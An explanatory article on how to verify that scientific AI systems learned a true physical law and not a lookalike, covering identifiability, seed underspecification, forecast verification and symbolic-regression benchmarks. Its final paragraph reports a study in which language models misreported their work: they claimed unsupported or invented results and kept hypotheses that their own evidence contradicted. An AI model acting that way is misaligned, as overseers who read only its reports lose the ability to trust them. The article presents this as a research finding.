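# Verifying that a scientific AI system learned the intended law and not a lookalike

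## What it means for a model to learn a lookalike

Scientists train a machine-learning model on records of how some part of the world behaved until its predictions closely match those records. The model may then have learned the intended law, meaning the mechanism it is supposed to capture, or a lookalike, meaning a different rule that agrees with the law on those records but departs from it elsewhere. The error on the records is equally low in both cases, so an overseer deciding whether to rely on the model needs another way to tell which one it learned.

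### Three kinds of system

Symbolic regression searches for an equation that relates the columns of a table of measurements, where each column holds one quantity. In ordinary curve fitting, a person chooses the form of the equation and the computer finds the constants, but symbolic regression has to find both. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (King, 2026) traces the method back to BACON, a program by Patrick Langley, Gary Bradshaw, Jan Żytkow and Herbert Simon. BACON rediscovered forms of well-known laws by looking for ratios, products and differences that stayed constant across a table. Because symbolic regression produces an equation, a physicist can at least read the result.

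A learned simulator is a neural network that predicts the next state of a physical system from its present state. For colliding balls, it takes their positions and velocities at one instant and predicts their positions and velocities a moment later. Feeding each prediction back in as the next input produces a long simulation, called a rollout. The rule the network follows is spread over its numerical weights, often millions of them, and nobody can read it directly from them.

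A climate emulator is a learned simulator of the atmosphere, the ocean or both. It takes gridded maps of temperature, wind, humidity and similar variables, usually with forcings (outside influences such as the carbon dioxide concentration), and predicts the same maps some hours later. Repeating this step, called a rollout, can simulate many years. The training data come either from a physics-based climate model or from a reanalysis, usually ERA5, which is a gridded reconstruction of past weather that combines observations with a physics-based model. *Recommendations for Comprehensive and Independent Evaluation of Machine Learning-Based Earth System Models* (Ullrich, Barnes and colleagues, 2024) reserves the word "emulator" for networks that copy a single physics-based model, but looser usage includes networks trained on reanalysis. Emulators are attractive because they run at least ten times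 faster than the models they copy, which lets researchers run very large sets of simulations.

### A pendulum with two laws

A weight on a light rod of length L obeys the equation

d²θ/dt² + (g/L) sin θ = 0,

where θ is the angle from the vertical in radians and g is the acceleration of gravity. The sine is a nuisance. Because of it, the exact period is an integral that nobody can write in elementary functions. Textbooks therefore replace sin θ with θ, which is nearly equal for small angles, and get the familiar T₀ = 2π√(L/g). The width of the swing has dropped out of the formula altogether.

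In the exact law, the period depends on how wide the pendulum swings. If θ₀ is the widest angle it reaches, the true period is roughly T₀ × (1 + θ₀²/16), a correction that Lima and Arun, in *An accurate formula for the period of a simple pendulum*, credit to Bernoulli in 1749. At 5°, or 0.087 radians, the correction is 0.087²/16, or about 0.05%. This approximation becomes too inaccurate for wider swings, so the ratios from 15° upward in the table below are exact values from Gatland (2007), in *Systematic approximations for the period of a finite amplitude pendulum*. The last column gives the difference between the true and textbook periods for a pendulum one metre long, whose textbook period is 2.006 seconds.

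| Widest angle | True period ÷ textbook period | Gap for a 1 m pendulum |
|---|---|---|
| 5° | 1.0005 | 1 millisecond |
| 15° | 1.0043 | 9 milliseconds |
| 30° | 1.0174 | 35 milliseconds |
| 45° | 1.0400 | 80 milliseconds |
| 60° | 1.0732 | 147 milliseconds |
| 90° | 1.1803 | 362 milliseconds |

At 90° the true period is about 18% longer than the formula gives.

Now suppose a laboratory records hundreds of swings, none wider than 5°, with a stopwatch. Lima and Arun put the typical stopwatch error at 0.1%, which is twice the gap at 5°. A symbolic regression program that works on this table will very likely return 2π√(L/g), since nothing longer fits any better. A learned simulator is no safer. To predict the next angle it needs the restoring force, and at 5° a force proportional to θ differs from one proportional to sin θ by about 0.1%. At 90°, θ is 1.57 and sin θ is 1, so a network that settled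 on the first rule would pull the weight back 57% too hard and bring it home too early. More small swings help only as far as averaging can shrink the timing error. A few releases from 90° would settle the matter with a cheap stopwatch. (Other rules fit the small swings too, and that non-uniqueness has a mathematics of its own.)

Sometimes the data show the difference between the law and its lookalike, and people still miss it. Holmes, Wieman and Bonn (2015), in *Teaching critical thinking*, had first-year physics students time a pendulum at 10° and at 20°, where the true periods differ by about 0.6%. Few students noted any disagreement with the textbook model, and many of those told to refine their measurements wrote that they wanted better data to get closer agreement. A symbolic regression program that heavily penalizes long formulas can make much the same mistake by discarding a real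 dependence on angle as noise.

The textbook formula for a pendulum's period, 2π√(L/g), is still sound science within its known limits. Its error stays below 0.1% for amplitudes up to 7° and below 0.5% up to 16°, so a clockmaker who knows those figures can use it safely. Physicists have since published better approximations, each with stated limits. Bernoulli's correction, for example, is accurate to 0.1% up to 41°. Gatland derived pairs of formulas in which one gives a value below the true period and the other a value above it. At 60°, one pair gives 1.0713 and 1.0742 times the textbook value, and the true period is 1.0732 times that value. A user can therefore see how far off the answer could be without computing the exact period.

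A lookalike inside a trained model doesn't come with such limits. Nobody derived it by dropping a term from a fuller equation, so nobody knows which term is missing or at what angle that term begins to matter. Not knowing the range where the lookalike holds is a much bigger problem than the approximation itself.

For a simulator, the range also includes how long it runs. *Finding the period of a simple pendulum* (2018) works through the 45° case, where the textbook period is only 4% too short. After about 13 swings, the approximate pendulum is half a period out of step, so it is at one end of its arc when the real one is at the other. A simulator's errors build up over a rollout in the same way.

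### Three claims in "it learned the law"

Saying that a model learned the law can mean any of three things, and evidence for one is often poor evidence for the others.

The weakest claim is the predictive one, that the model gives right answers on new data like its training data. The textbook formula easily passes this test on new swings below 5°.

A stronger, interventional claim is that when someone changes one input and keeps the rest fixed, the model's answer changes the way the real system's behavior would. The textbook formula correctly predicts how the period changes with a longer rod, but not with a wider release angle. If every recording came from one building, gravity never varied, and the search may have returned T = 2.006√L, with g absorbed into the constant. That formula works for every gently swinging pendulum in the building, but on the Moon the true period would be about two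 and a half times its prediction.

The mechanistic claim is that the computation inside the model matches the mechanism. For the pendulum, this would mean that some quantity inside the network behaves like sin θ and determines the acceleration. Correct responses do not establish this, because a big enough lookup table, with a period for every length, angle and strength of gravity, would respond correctly to all three interventions without containing any mechanics. Similarly, a network could predict planetary orbits of the kind Kepler described without computing the Newtonian force behind them. The mechanistic claim matters because, if it is true, there is some reason to trust the model in conditions that nobody has tried.

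Which of these claims a user needs depends on the job. Ullrich and colleagues list the main uses of Earth system models, the large physics-based simulations that climate scientists run, and these uses can be sorted fairly well by the claim they require. A forecast for next week needs only the predictive claim. So does a huge set of simulated present-day seasons made to count rare storms, although its predictions must also hold for extremes, where training examples are scarce. Working out how much of an observed warming trend comes from greenhouse gases requires an interventional claim, because it depends on what would have happened without them. Estimating how far the planet warms for a given rise in carbon dioxide requires one too. A researcher who wants to learn from the model why rain follows a heat wave needs the mechanistic claim, or at least a great many interventional ones; otherwise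 the findings may be true of the network but not of the atmosphere. For tipping points, Ullrich and colleagues describe the role of machine learning as "unclear", because the topic lies so far outside any data.

### Whose law an emulator copies

Most scientific models are meant to learn a law of nature, but an emulator in the strict sense is meant to learn the law of its parent model, the physics-based program whose output served as training data. Parent models only approximate nature, because they run on a coarse grid and represent clouds and other small-scale processes with simplified rules. Ullrich and colleagues describe some of these assumptions as crude and the resulting biases as significant.

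Suppose a programmer writes a pendulum simulator that uses θ in place of sin θ, and someone trains a network on its output to emulate the simulator. The small-angle rule is now the intended law, so a network that correctly predicted how a real pendulum swings from 90° would be a faulty emulator.

Whether the network matches its parent and whether the parent matches the world are separate questions, but a comparison with observations tests both at once. Ullrich and colleagues chart such a comparison for ACE, a climate emulator from the research institute Ai2 that learned from a US climate model called E3SM. They score its rainfall against observations and its temperatures and winds against ERA5, alongside a set of ordinary climate models. The chart is useful, but a bad score could come from errors in either ACE's copy of E3SM or E3SM itself, and a good score could come from two errors that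 cancel.

Having a parent model also makes a network much easier to check, because an overseer can use some computer time to run the parent under conditions the network never saw and compare the answers. A network trained on observations of nature can't be checked this way. Networks that learn from reanalysis fall somewhere between the two cases. Their target is the real atmosphere, but the physics-based model behind the reanalysis filled the gaps where observations were sparse.

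### Hurricane forecasts and climate projections

Hurricane forecasting is a case where the predictive claim is enough. Every six hours, the US National Hurricane Center forecasts each storm's position and strength up to five days ahead. After the season, it compares those forecasts with a careful reconstruction of what each storm did. It first used AI-based models in real-time operations in the 2025 season. In *Forecast Verification Report*, Cangialosi, Martinez and colleagues (2026) report that the average of Google DeepMind's set of AI forecasts placed Atlantic storms slightly better than the center's own forecasters did from 12 to 72 hours ahead. In the eastern Pacific, it beat them from 48 to 120 hours ahead, in a year when the forecasters set accuracy records. The comparison leaves out the first few storms in each ocean because the model was not yet available.

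The lead has since grown. *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition* (Lowry, 2026) reports that through 6 September 2026 DeepMind's track forecasts beat the official ones by as much as 30% at five days, while the two were about level on storm strength. Much of that result must come from Pacific storms, because the Atlantic produced ten named storms all year and its single hurricane, Isaias, came in October, after Lowry's count (NOAA, *Hurricane season wrap-up*, 2026). For Isaias, DeepMind's model pointed to the western Florida Panhandle from the start, while conventional models first pointed towards southeastern Louisiana (Meszaros, *How AI is transforming hurricane forecasts*, 2026). The storm came ashore near Destin, in the Panhandle.

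Nobody can fully explain why DeepMind's cyclone model is so accurate. A hurricane's strength depends on fine-scale processes around its core, and forecasters had assumed that predicting it took a very fine grid, but the model works from data at 28 kilometres. Google DeepMind's *AI model achieves breakthrough in forecasting cyclones* (2026) calls its accuracy at that resolution "an open research question". Michigan Public (2025) told its audience that such models know nothing about physics, which goes further than the evidence does. The model does not forecast by solving the equations of the atmosphere, but its developers trained it on nearly 20 terabytes of atmospheric data and the records of almost 5,000 storms. The mechanistic claim is about what the network computes after that training, and the evidence does not settle whether it has learned any physics.

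Forecasters would like to know why the models produce the results they do, and Wallace Hogsett of the Hurricane Center mentions active research into the question in the National Weather Service's *A Q&A with NHC Science Operation Officer Wallace Hogsett*. The center did not have to wait for an answer before using the models, because a five-day forecast can be checked against the storm within five days, next year's storms mostly resemble those in the training data, and forecasters have other models to use when one goes wrong.

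Regular checking also reveals a model's limits. Maier-Gerber, Cook and colleagues (2026), in *Improving tropical cyclone intensity forecasts with a simple AI correction*, report that AI weather models persistently tend to make storms too weak. *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (2026) compared two such models with a leading physics-based system on the storms of 2025. The AI models tracked most storms better, but their winds were still biased weak after extra training on operational data. Because the direction of this error is known, people can correct for it. Maier-Gerber and colleagues built a correction for the European forecasting centre's AI model, and when the centre's developers tried it on the 2025 storms, it cut the model's error on storm strength to about a third of its previous size.

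Climate projections can't be routinely checked against outcomes as hurricane forecasts can. Ullrich and colleagues point out that there are no historical observations of the state of the planet that a projection for the 2090s describes. The existing record is short, covers a fairly steady climate and includes only one of the many courses the weather could have taken. Much of it may already be in the training data, which makes it useless as a fresh test. A network can reproduce the statistics of that record without having learned the physics, and its score would not reveal this. Ullrich and colleagues therefore ask that climate models "get the right answer for the right reasons". Hurricane forecasters don't have to require this of a model before using it. An overseer can at least test a climate emulator by running its parent model at a higher carbon dioxide concentration and checking whether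 the emulator gives similar results. That test doesn't show whether the parent model is right about the 2090s, and the observations that could show it will come too late to be useful.

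## When the data fit more than one law

Suppose a table has two inputs, S and C, and an output y, and in every row C happens to be twice S. The formulas y = 3S and y = S + C then fit every row equally well. But if someone raises S by 4 and leaves C unchanged, y rises by 12 under the first formula and by 4 under the second.

More rows don't help as long as C is always twice S, because y = aS + bC fits whenever a + 2b = 3. One such formula is y = 1.5C, in which S has no effect. A single row in which C is not twice S would leave only one formula of this form that fits. Inputs that vary together are confounded, which is common in records of nature because nobody sets the inputs. Carbon dioxide and sea surface temperature, for example, have mostly risen together. A law is identifiable if the data single it out within a stated class of candidates.

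### One wave, two equations

A soliton is a single hump of water that travels along a channel without changing shape. The Korteweg-de Vries equation, or KdV, describes such waves in shallow water:

u_t = −6u u_x − u_xxx

Here u is the height of the water above its resting level, u_t is how fast that height changes in time, u_x is the slope along the channel and u_xxx is the third derivative along the channel. Its soliton solution is

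u = (c/2) sech²((√c/2)(x − ct)),

where c is the speed and sech is 1/cosh. The peak is c/2 high, so a wave twice as tall moves twice as fast.

The same hump also solves a simpler equation, the one-way wave equation u_t = −c u_x, under which any shape slides along at a fixed speed c. If we write the wave as f(x − ct), then u_t = −cf′ and u_x = f′, so the one-way equation holds. The sech² shape also satisfies f″ = cf − 3f², so f‴ = cf′ − 6ff′. Substituting this into the right side of KdV, −6ff′ − f‴, gives −cf′, which is again u_t.

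*Symbolic Recovery of Differential Equations* (Scholl, Bacho and colleagues, 2022) has a sign error in the 6uu_x term. It gives the equation as u_t = 6uu_x − u_xxx beside the same positive hump, but the upside-down wave, −u, solves that version instead. The error doesn't affect the paper's argument.

Rudy, Brunton and colleagues pointed out the overlap in *Data-driven discovery of partial differential equations* (2016), which introduced a search method called PDE-FIND. The method computes candidate terms, such as u_x, uu_x and u_xxx, at every grid point and looks for a short combination that adds up to u_t. With a single soliton, one term is enough, so the method picks the one-way equation. *Discover governing differential equations from evolving systems* (2023) describes a similar test with noise-free waves. A wave of speed 5 gave a one-way equation with c = 5, and a wave of speed 1 gave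 one with c = 1. Neither run found KdV, although both waves obey it.

Putting the two waves in one dataset rules out the one-way equation, because no single c fits both, while KdV fits both without any adjustment. The one-way equation fitted to the fast wave would place the slow wave at 50 after ten units of time, when it had only reached 10.

Rudy and colleagues write that two amplitudes determine the equation uniquely. That is right for the choice between these two equations, but it isn't right for all the equations one could write. Every single soliton, whatever its speed, satisfies

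u u_xx − u_x² + u³ = 0,

as the formulas above confirm. Adding any multiple of the left-hand side to KdV therefore gives another equation that fits every single soliton ever recorded. To catch it, an experimenter needs two humps in the channel at once. At the lowest point between them the slope is zero and the surface curves upward, so the left-hand side is positive and the extra term shows.

A version of this test has now succeeded with real water. In *Rediscovering shallow water equations from experimental data*, Heinrich, Seth and colleagues (2025) filmed solitons in a simple flume and used two different methods to recover an equation closely related to KdV. They take the agreement as a sign that the equation is inherent in the data. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because two methods could also agree on the one-way equation if the data for both contained only one wave. Their better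 check was to solve the equation forward in time and compare the solution with runs they had not used.

### When a law is unique

Scholl and colleagues formulated the problem mathematically, using a list of features g₁, …, g_k, such as u, u_x and u_xx, and a class V of allowed functions, such as the linear ones. The data determine a unique law if exactly one function F in V satisfies u_t = F(g₁, …, g_k) at every observed point.

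Whether only one law fits depends on both the data and the terms the law may include. The function u = (x + 2t)eᵗ obeys u_t = u + 2u_x, and no other linear law in u and u_x fits it. If u_xx is also allowed, infinitely many laws fit, because u_xx is zero everywhere for this function and any multiple of it can be added to the law.

Suppose F fits the data and some non-zero function H in V equals zero at every observed combination of feature values. Then F + H is a different law that fits the data just as well. Conversely, if two different laws F and G both fit, then F − G is such an H. The argument requires sums and differences of functions in V to stay in V. In the opening example, H is 2S − C, and adding it to S + C gives 3S. For the soliton, H is c u_x − 6uu_x − u_xxx, and adding it to the one-way equation gives KdV.

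So the law is unique exactly when no such H exists, and the larger the class, the harder that is to guarantee.

| Laws allowed | What guarantees a unique law | Can the law be unique without it? |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | No feature is a weighted sum of the others | No |
| Polynomial | No polynomial equation links the features | No |
| Analytic | The features' Jacobian has full rank at one point or more | Yes |
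| Continuous | The feature values come arbitrarily close to every possible combination | No |

A function is analytic if a power series describes it around each point, as is true of polynomials, exponentials, sines and most functions physicists use. The Jacobian is the matrix of the features' rates of change with respect to t and x. If it has full rank at some point, small steps in t and x move the features in k independent directions, so the observed values fill a small solid patch of feature space. An analytic function that is zero on such a patch is zero everywhere, which rules out H.

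No KdV recording can pass this test, however rich it is. The feature values depend on only two variables, t and x, so they cover at most a two-dimensional surface, but KdV in its usual form uses four features (u and its first three space derivatives). Scholl and colleagues instead list all products of the features up to some degree and search for a combination that vanishes. For the single soliton, they found one at degree two.

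If the laws are only assumed to be continuous, the condition is almost impossible to meet. A continuous function can be zero at every data point and nonzero in any gap between them, so the data must leave no gaps, even at arbitrarily large values. Neural networks can approximate any continuous function on a bounded region, so this row applies to learned simulators unless their training steers them toward better-behaved functions.

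### What recordings of a moving system can settle

The frictionless pendulum shows how a very ordinary system defeats identification. During one swing of fixed width, the energy E = ½ω² − (g/L) cos θ keeps a constant value E₀, where ω is the angular speed and the units leave out the mass and length. The equation

d²θ/dt² = −(g/L) sin θ + k(E − E₀)

therefore reproduces that swing exactly for any number k, and it is wrong for every wider or narrower swing. Recording a second swing with energy E₁ only changes the extra term to k(E − E₀)(E − E₁).

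Shumaylov, Zaika and colleagues (2025), in *When is a System Discoverable from Data?*, prove the general version: if a system has a conserved quantity of this kind, no single trajectory determines its law among analytic ones. One trajectory can be enough for a chaotic system, because it passes through so many states. For a chaotic analytic system with d variables, it is enough if the attractor, the set the trajectory settles onto, has a dimension above d − 1. The Lorenz system, the standard example of chaos, has three variables and an attractor of dimension about 2.06, just above the required 2.

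The subtitle of their paper, "Discovery Requires Chaos", is stronger than its theorems. One of their examples is a non-chaotic system that spirals to rest, and a single trajectory is enough to determine its law among analytic laws. A pendulum with a little friction spirals to rest in much the same way, so friction helps identify its law. Shumaylov and colleagues also suggest that chaos partly explains why AI forecasts the weather so well. That seems plausible for weather, but chaos doesn't expose the atmosphere to different carbon dioxide levels.

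For several trajectories, *Recovering Governing Equations from Solution Data* (Pan and Bölcskei, 2026) gives an exact condition for identifying linear systems, in which each variable changes at a rate that is a weighted sum of all the variables. With d variables, the data determine the law if and only if the starting points span all d dimensions. If one variable starts at zero and stays there in every recording, for instance, its influence on the others never appears.

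Pan and Bölcskei prove that if the only assumption about a nonlinear law is a limit on how steeply it can change, trajectories from a region of starting points determine the law inside that region. For systems with one variable, they also prove that two laws can agree on every trajectory from the region yet differ at every point beyond a small margin around it. Under the stronger assumption that the law is a polynomial of known degree q with leading coefficient 1, trajectories from q different starting points determine it everywhere. This assumption, rather than better data, makes the extrapolation possible.

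**Sparse systems.** Mathematicians had shown that almost every linear system is identifiable from one trajectory, and modellers often cite this result for reassurance. *Identifiability Challenges in Sparse Linear Ordinary Differential Equations* (Casolo, Becker and Kilbertus, 2025) shows that the result does not carry over to sparse systems, where most variables don't affect one another. The reason is the same as in the S and C problem. If nothing acts on two of the variables, both stay constant, so their ratio never changes and nobody can separate their effects on the other variables.

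For a random system of n variables with a fraction p of zero entries, the probability that no trajectory identifies it is at least

1 − (1 − pⁿ)ⁿ − npⁿ(1 − pⁿ)ⁿ⁻¹.

With ten variables, this comes to 29% when 80% of the entries are zero and 91% when 90% are. Large systems have a sharp threshold at p = 1 − ln(n)/n, or ln(n) links per variable, and systems much sparser than that are almost surely unidentifiable. Real gene networks are sparser than the threshold. For example, a poplar network with 1,690 genes has roughly five links per gene, while the threshold is about 7.4. Real networks are not random, so the formula is only a guide.

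Casolo and colleagues then ran two popular methods on simulated systems of 3 to 50 variables: SINDy, which does sparse regression on a library of terms, and a neural network that learns the rates of change. They kept only the models that reproduced the observed trajectory well. Even these models generally made more mistakes about which variables influence which when the true system was sparser.

**Noise.** All of the uniqueness results so far assume perfect measurements. Hauger, Scholl and Kutyniok (2024), in *Robust Identifiability for Symbolic Recovery of Differential Equations*, drop that assumption. They arrange the measured features as columns of a matrix and compute ρ, its smallest singular value divided by its largest. With perfect data, ρ is zero exactly when some weighted sum of the columns vanishes, so that more than one linear law fits. Now let ε be a bound on the total measurement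 error in the matrix, and let s₁ and s_k be the largest and smallest singular values it would have without noise. If the law is not unique, then

ρ ≤ ε/(s₁ − ε),

and if it is unique, then

ρ ≥ (s_k − ε)/(s₁ + ε),

provided that ε is small enough for both bounds to be positive. A value of ρ that breaks one bound rules out that case. When the noise is too large, ρ satisfies both and there is no verdict.

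In their simulations, the method recognized unique linear laws until the noise level reached 0.1, but it recognized non-unique ones only up to about 0.00001, because even slight noise breaks an exact relation like C = 2S. This is a problem for an overseer, who most needs a warning when the law is not unique. The user must also estimate s₁ and s_k, since the noise-free matrix is unknown.

Longer recordings help only up to a point. For chaotic systems whose law is a combination of finitely many known terms, Shumaylov and colleagues bound the error of an ordinary least-squares fit by a multiple of δ + δ_v + √(1/T), where δ is an upper limit on the noise, δ_v is an upper limit on how fast the noise changes, and T is the length of the recording. A longer recording shrinks only the √(1/T) term, so the bound never falls below the same multiple of δ + δ_v.

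### Networks that agree on the test set

The S and C table can show what happens when a network trains on ambiguous data. The smallest possible network is y = aS + bC, and gradient descent trains it by repeatedly nudging a and b to reduce the error. Because C is always twice S, every nudge to b is twice the nudge to a. Training from a = b = 0 therefore ends at y = 0.6S + 1.2C. Starting from a = 1 and b = 0 gives y = 1.4S + 0.8C, and from a = 0 and b = 1 it gives y = 0.2S + 1.4C. All three have zero error on the table and on any test rows from the same source, but if S alone rises by 4, y changes by 2.4, 5.6 and 0.8 respectively.

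Larger networks also start from random weights, set by a number called the seed. In 2020 D'Amour and colleagues at Google popularized the name underspecification for the resulting problem. *Accounting for Underspecification in Statistical Claims of Model Superiority* (2025) defines it as a problem in which models with similar validation accuracy can differ substantially on data from outside the training distribution.

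This problem affects some learned simulators more than others. *Reliability of Probabilistic Emulation of Physical Systems* (2026) reports on models of four physical systems, each trained twice on the same data with different seeds. In one case the two copies had nearly equal one-step errors (0.00022 and 0.00021), but the accuracy of their rollouts differed visibly at long lead times. Most of the other rollouts agreed fairly well, so the problem was mild here.

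*When a neural surrogate cannot accelerate a solver* (2026) found a much wider spread. Five copies of one network, differing only in seed, kept a coupled simulation going for 70, 73, 75, 89 and 102 steps. Single runs had earlier suggested that two changes to another network, one of them doubling its width, were clearly harmful, but over five seeds each, neither made a detectable difference.

Retraining with new seeds is an easy way to find conditions where the data don't determine the answer, which are good places to run a new experiment. When the copies' predictions differ, at least some of them are wrong, but matching predictions aren't necessarily right, because the copies may share an inductive bias (a tendency to settle on one kind of function when the data leave a choice). For example, every copy of the small network that starts from a = b = 0 predicts 2.4, though nothing in the table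 supports that number over any other.

### Does the simplest formula win?

When several formulas fit the data, scientists usually choose the simplest. This works well for rejecting formulas with unnecessary terms. For example, the wave u = sin(x + t) solves u_t = u_x, and because u² + u_x² = 1, it also solves u_t = u_x + u² + u_x² − 1, but the first equation is clearly simpler. The same preference rules out the pendulum equation with the k(E − E₀) term and the extra soliton term from earlier.

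Choosing the simplest law fails when the data cover only a special case, because the law for a special case is often simpler than the full law. For example, the one-way equation has one term, while KdV has two. The textbook pendulum formula is shorter than the true one for the same reason. In the S and C table, 3S and 1.5C tie for simplest, and both are simpler than S + C. If S + C is the true law, choosing the simplest rules it out and still leaves a tie between the other two.

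Favouring simple laws does not help much either, even when the true law is simple. In the experiments by Casolo and colleagues, the true systems were sparse and both methods favoured sparse answers, but they still found wrong ones that fitted the data. *Symbolic Recovery of PDEs from Measurement Data* (Morina, Scholl and Holler, 2026) analyses a method that penalises complicated formulas. It proves that, in the ideal limit of complete, noise-free measurements, the method recovers a law that fits the data and has the smallest penalty. The proof needs a separate identifiability condition to show that this law is the true one.

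Another way to use simplicity is to allow only simple laws from the start. This makes uniqueness easier to prove, but the only simple law that fits the data may not be the intended one. Scholl and colleagues ran their test on a single soliton, allowing only linear laws, and correctly confirmed that the one-way wave equation was the unique answer. That equation still gives the wrong speed for a wave of a different height.

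## Recovering a formula whose answer is known

Even when only one law fits the data, a program may fail to find it. The usual test of a symbolic regression program is to generate a table of data from a known law and check whether the program recovers that law.

### How the search works

A symbolic regression program stores each candidate formula as a tree. For the textbook pendulum formula, 2π√(L/g), the top node is a multiplication. One branch holds 2π, and the other holds a square root with a division below it and L and g at the ends. The program makes new candidates by changing an operator, adding a branch or swapping branches between two trees. Older programs do this at random to a population of formulas and keep the ones that score well. Newer ones often get their candidates from a neural network or a language model (such as GPT-6, trained on a large amount of text).

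*When Good Equations Get Bad Scores* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes modern methods as two nested loops. The outer loop proposes a structure, a formula with blanks for the constants. For example, sin(2x) and sin(3.3x + π) share the structure sin(ax + b). The inner loop looks for the constants that minimize mean squared error on the data. The lowest error it finds becomes the structure's score, and the outer loop uses the scores to decide what to try next.

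Choosing by error alone would favour ever longer formulas, because each extra constant can fit a little more noise. Many programs therefore also count the nodes in the tree and weigh accuracy against size. The table below shows this comparison, done by hand, for the pendulum, using the six exact periods listed earlier for swings from 5° to 90°. The constants are least-squares fits, θ₀ is the widest angle in radians, and a power counts as repeated multiplication.

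| Formula for true period ÷ textbook period | Nodes | Typical error |
|---|---|---|
| 1.053 | 1 | 0.062 |
| 1 + 0.0716θ₀² | 7 | 0.0033 |
| 1 + 0.0619θ₀² + 0.0045θ₀⁴ | 17 | 0.0001 |

The right choice depends on the noise. The second formula is off by about 0.3%, so a stopwatch accurate to 0.1% justifies the third formula's extra nodes. With a stopwatch accurate to 1%, the two formulas are indistinguishable, and the program should stop at seven nodes. The fitted constant in the second formula is 0.0716, rather than the 1/16 (0.0625) in Bernoulli's correction, because that one term compensates for all the missing ones.

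### Fit, form and edit distance

Most tests score fit with the normalized mean squared error, which divides the formula's squared error by the squared error of always guessing the average. A score of 0 is a perfect fit, and 1 is no better than guessing the average. Symbolic accuracy is a yes-or-no score for form. A formula passes if it matches the true one after algebraic rearrangement, usually ignoring the constants.

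Edit distance gives partial credit. It counts how many nodes must be changed, added or deleted to turn one formula's tree into the other's, usually relative to the size of the trees. *SymbolicArena* (2026) first simplifies both formulas, because a(b + c) and ab + ac are the same formula with different trees. It then checks whether they are equivalent. If they aren't, it gives partial credit based on tree distance and on having the right variables and operators. A formula can be a small edit distance from the correct one and still be physically very wrong. Replacing r² with r^1.5 in the law of gravity changes one node, but at 100 times the distance the force falls by a factor of 1,000 instead of 10,000.

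A formula with the wrong form can fit the data well, and one with the right form can fit badly. Suppose the true law is y = sin(6x) and the data are noise-free measurements from x = 0 to 2π.

| Candidate | Normalized error | Right form? |
|---|---|---|
| sin(6x) + 0.01x | 0.003 | No |
| 0 | 1 | No |
| sin(bx), with b stuck at 1.06 | 1.99 | Yes |

The first candidate fits the data almost perfectly, but its error grows without limit as x increases. The last has exactly the right structure but scores worse than a flat line because the inner loop fails to find the correct value of b, which is 6. The loop starts at b = 1 and moves downhill in small steps, so it stops at the nearest local minimum of the error, near b = 1.06.

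Wang and colleagues show that this happens often in practice. They refitted the discarded formulas in the logs of LLM-SR, a program that gets its candidates from a language model. On average, 22% of these formulas would have beaten the best formula at the time, and in the worst run 66% would have. These figures are not counts of lost discoveries, because a formula can fit better without being the right law. In a separate test on 200 promising structures, a common fitting routine started from a single point left 70% of them with more than three times the lowest error reached by any of four routines. Random restarts only cut that to 54.5%. Their own routine solves exactly for the constants that enter linearly and starts the search for the others from points that give clearly different predictions, and it cut the figure to 9.5%.

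The new fitting routine raised the share of biology formulas that the program PySR recovered from 13% to 29%, but the share of physics formulas rose only from zero to 2%. The same experiments showed that a formula can fit the data closely and still have the wrong structure. On 36 chemistry problems, a program called uDSR reached a normalized error of 0.0000004 but recovered the right structure in only 11% of them.

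Evaluators also have to decide how close a formula must be to the true one to count as recovered. *AgenticEvolve* (2026) uses a script with fixed rules. A formula is exact if it equals the true one apart from its constants. It still counts as recovered if it has extra terms, provided that removing any of them changes the output by less than a thousandth of the target's standard deviation. In both cases, the error must also stay below that limit at every training point. Under these rules, sin(6x) + 0.00001x passes as a recovery of sin(6x), but sin(6x) + 0.01x fails.

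### The Feynman equations

The standard known-answer test uses 100 physics equations that Silviu-Marian Udrescu and Max Tegmark published in 2020 to evaluate their program, AI Feynman. In 2021, the SRBench benchmark combined these equations with a set of dynamical systems, giving researchers a common set of problems for comparing programs.

The 2022 paper introducing a later benchmark, SRSD, argued that the variables in the Feynman data had no physical meaning. Masses, distances and charges took values from small ranges of plain numbers, and even the speed of light varied from row to row. A program could pass without handling the very large and very small values that occur in real physics. SRSD kept the equations and gave the variables realistic ranges. Scores continued to rise, and in 2025 one method reached an exact recovery rate of 91.6% on the Feynman equations.

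By then many programs used language models, which can pass this test without using the data. A model that sees columns labelled "length", "gravitational acceleration" and "period" can write down 2π√(L/g) from memory. *LLM-SRBench* (Shojaee, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) found signs of this when a small language model proposed formulas for the Feynman problems. The error dropped suddenly within the first few tries, whereas a real search would have lowered it gradually. A later audit measured recall by giving models only the names and units of the variables. GPT-6 reproduced 76% of the Feynman formulas.

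A correct answer from memory doesn't show whether a model would detect a disagreement between the data and the textbook, such as the one that appears when a pendulum swings widely. Remembered physics is still useful in scientific work, and a model should retain it.

### Tests that memory can't pass

Shojaee and colleagues built 239 problems meant to prevent models from succeeding by recalling known formulas. For 111 of them, they solved a Feynman equation for a different variable, much as one might rearrange the formula for a pendulum's period to find g. The other 128 combine familiar terms with invented ones. For example, a reaction rate might contain the ordinary term −kA², where A is a concentration, plus an invented saturation term such as kA²/(1 + βA⁴). The best results were 31.5% on the rearranged equations and 28.1% on those with invented terms, but the language models tested are now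 well out of date.

A model can still solve some problems in the rearranged set from memory. Shojaee and colleagues removed the problems that a language model could solve without data, but GPT-4o-mini got 7.2% of the remaining ones right without seeing any data. Guessing without data almost never worked on the invented equations, so they are the better test.

*NewtonBench* (2025) alters known laws of physics. Its 324 tasks cover 12 areas of physics, and a typical one replaces the r² in Newton's law of gravity with r^1.5. *Model Discovery Agent* (2026) notes that the units still balance, so a model can't spot the change by checking dimensions. The model also has to choose its own experiments, for example by setting two masses and the distance between them, then reading off the force. In the harder tasks, the law is part of a larger system.

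*Steering Automated Scientific Discovery via Audited Epistemic Exploration* (Yu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) tested three models. The best, Muse-Glimmer-30B, recovered 66.5% of the laws with a plain setup. It found 94% of the easiest laws when they stood alone and 12.5% of the hardest ones inside complex systems. Yu and colleagues then added software that records each hypothesis, marks whether each experiment supports it, conflicts with it or is neutral, and makes the model review the whole record before it answers. This raised the share of laws recovered to 72.1%.

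In a quarter of the 243 runs they analysed with a smaller model, the model made claims its own data did not support, sometimes by misreading a result and sometimes by inventing one. In 16% it recognized that the evidence conflicted with its hypothesis and kept the hypothesis anyway. An overseer who reads only the final report would miss both problems. The added software reduced their rates to 20% and 9.5%, respectively.

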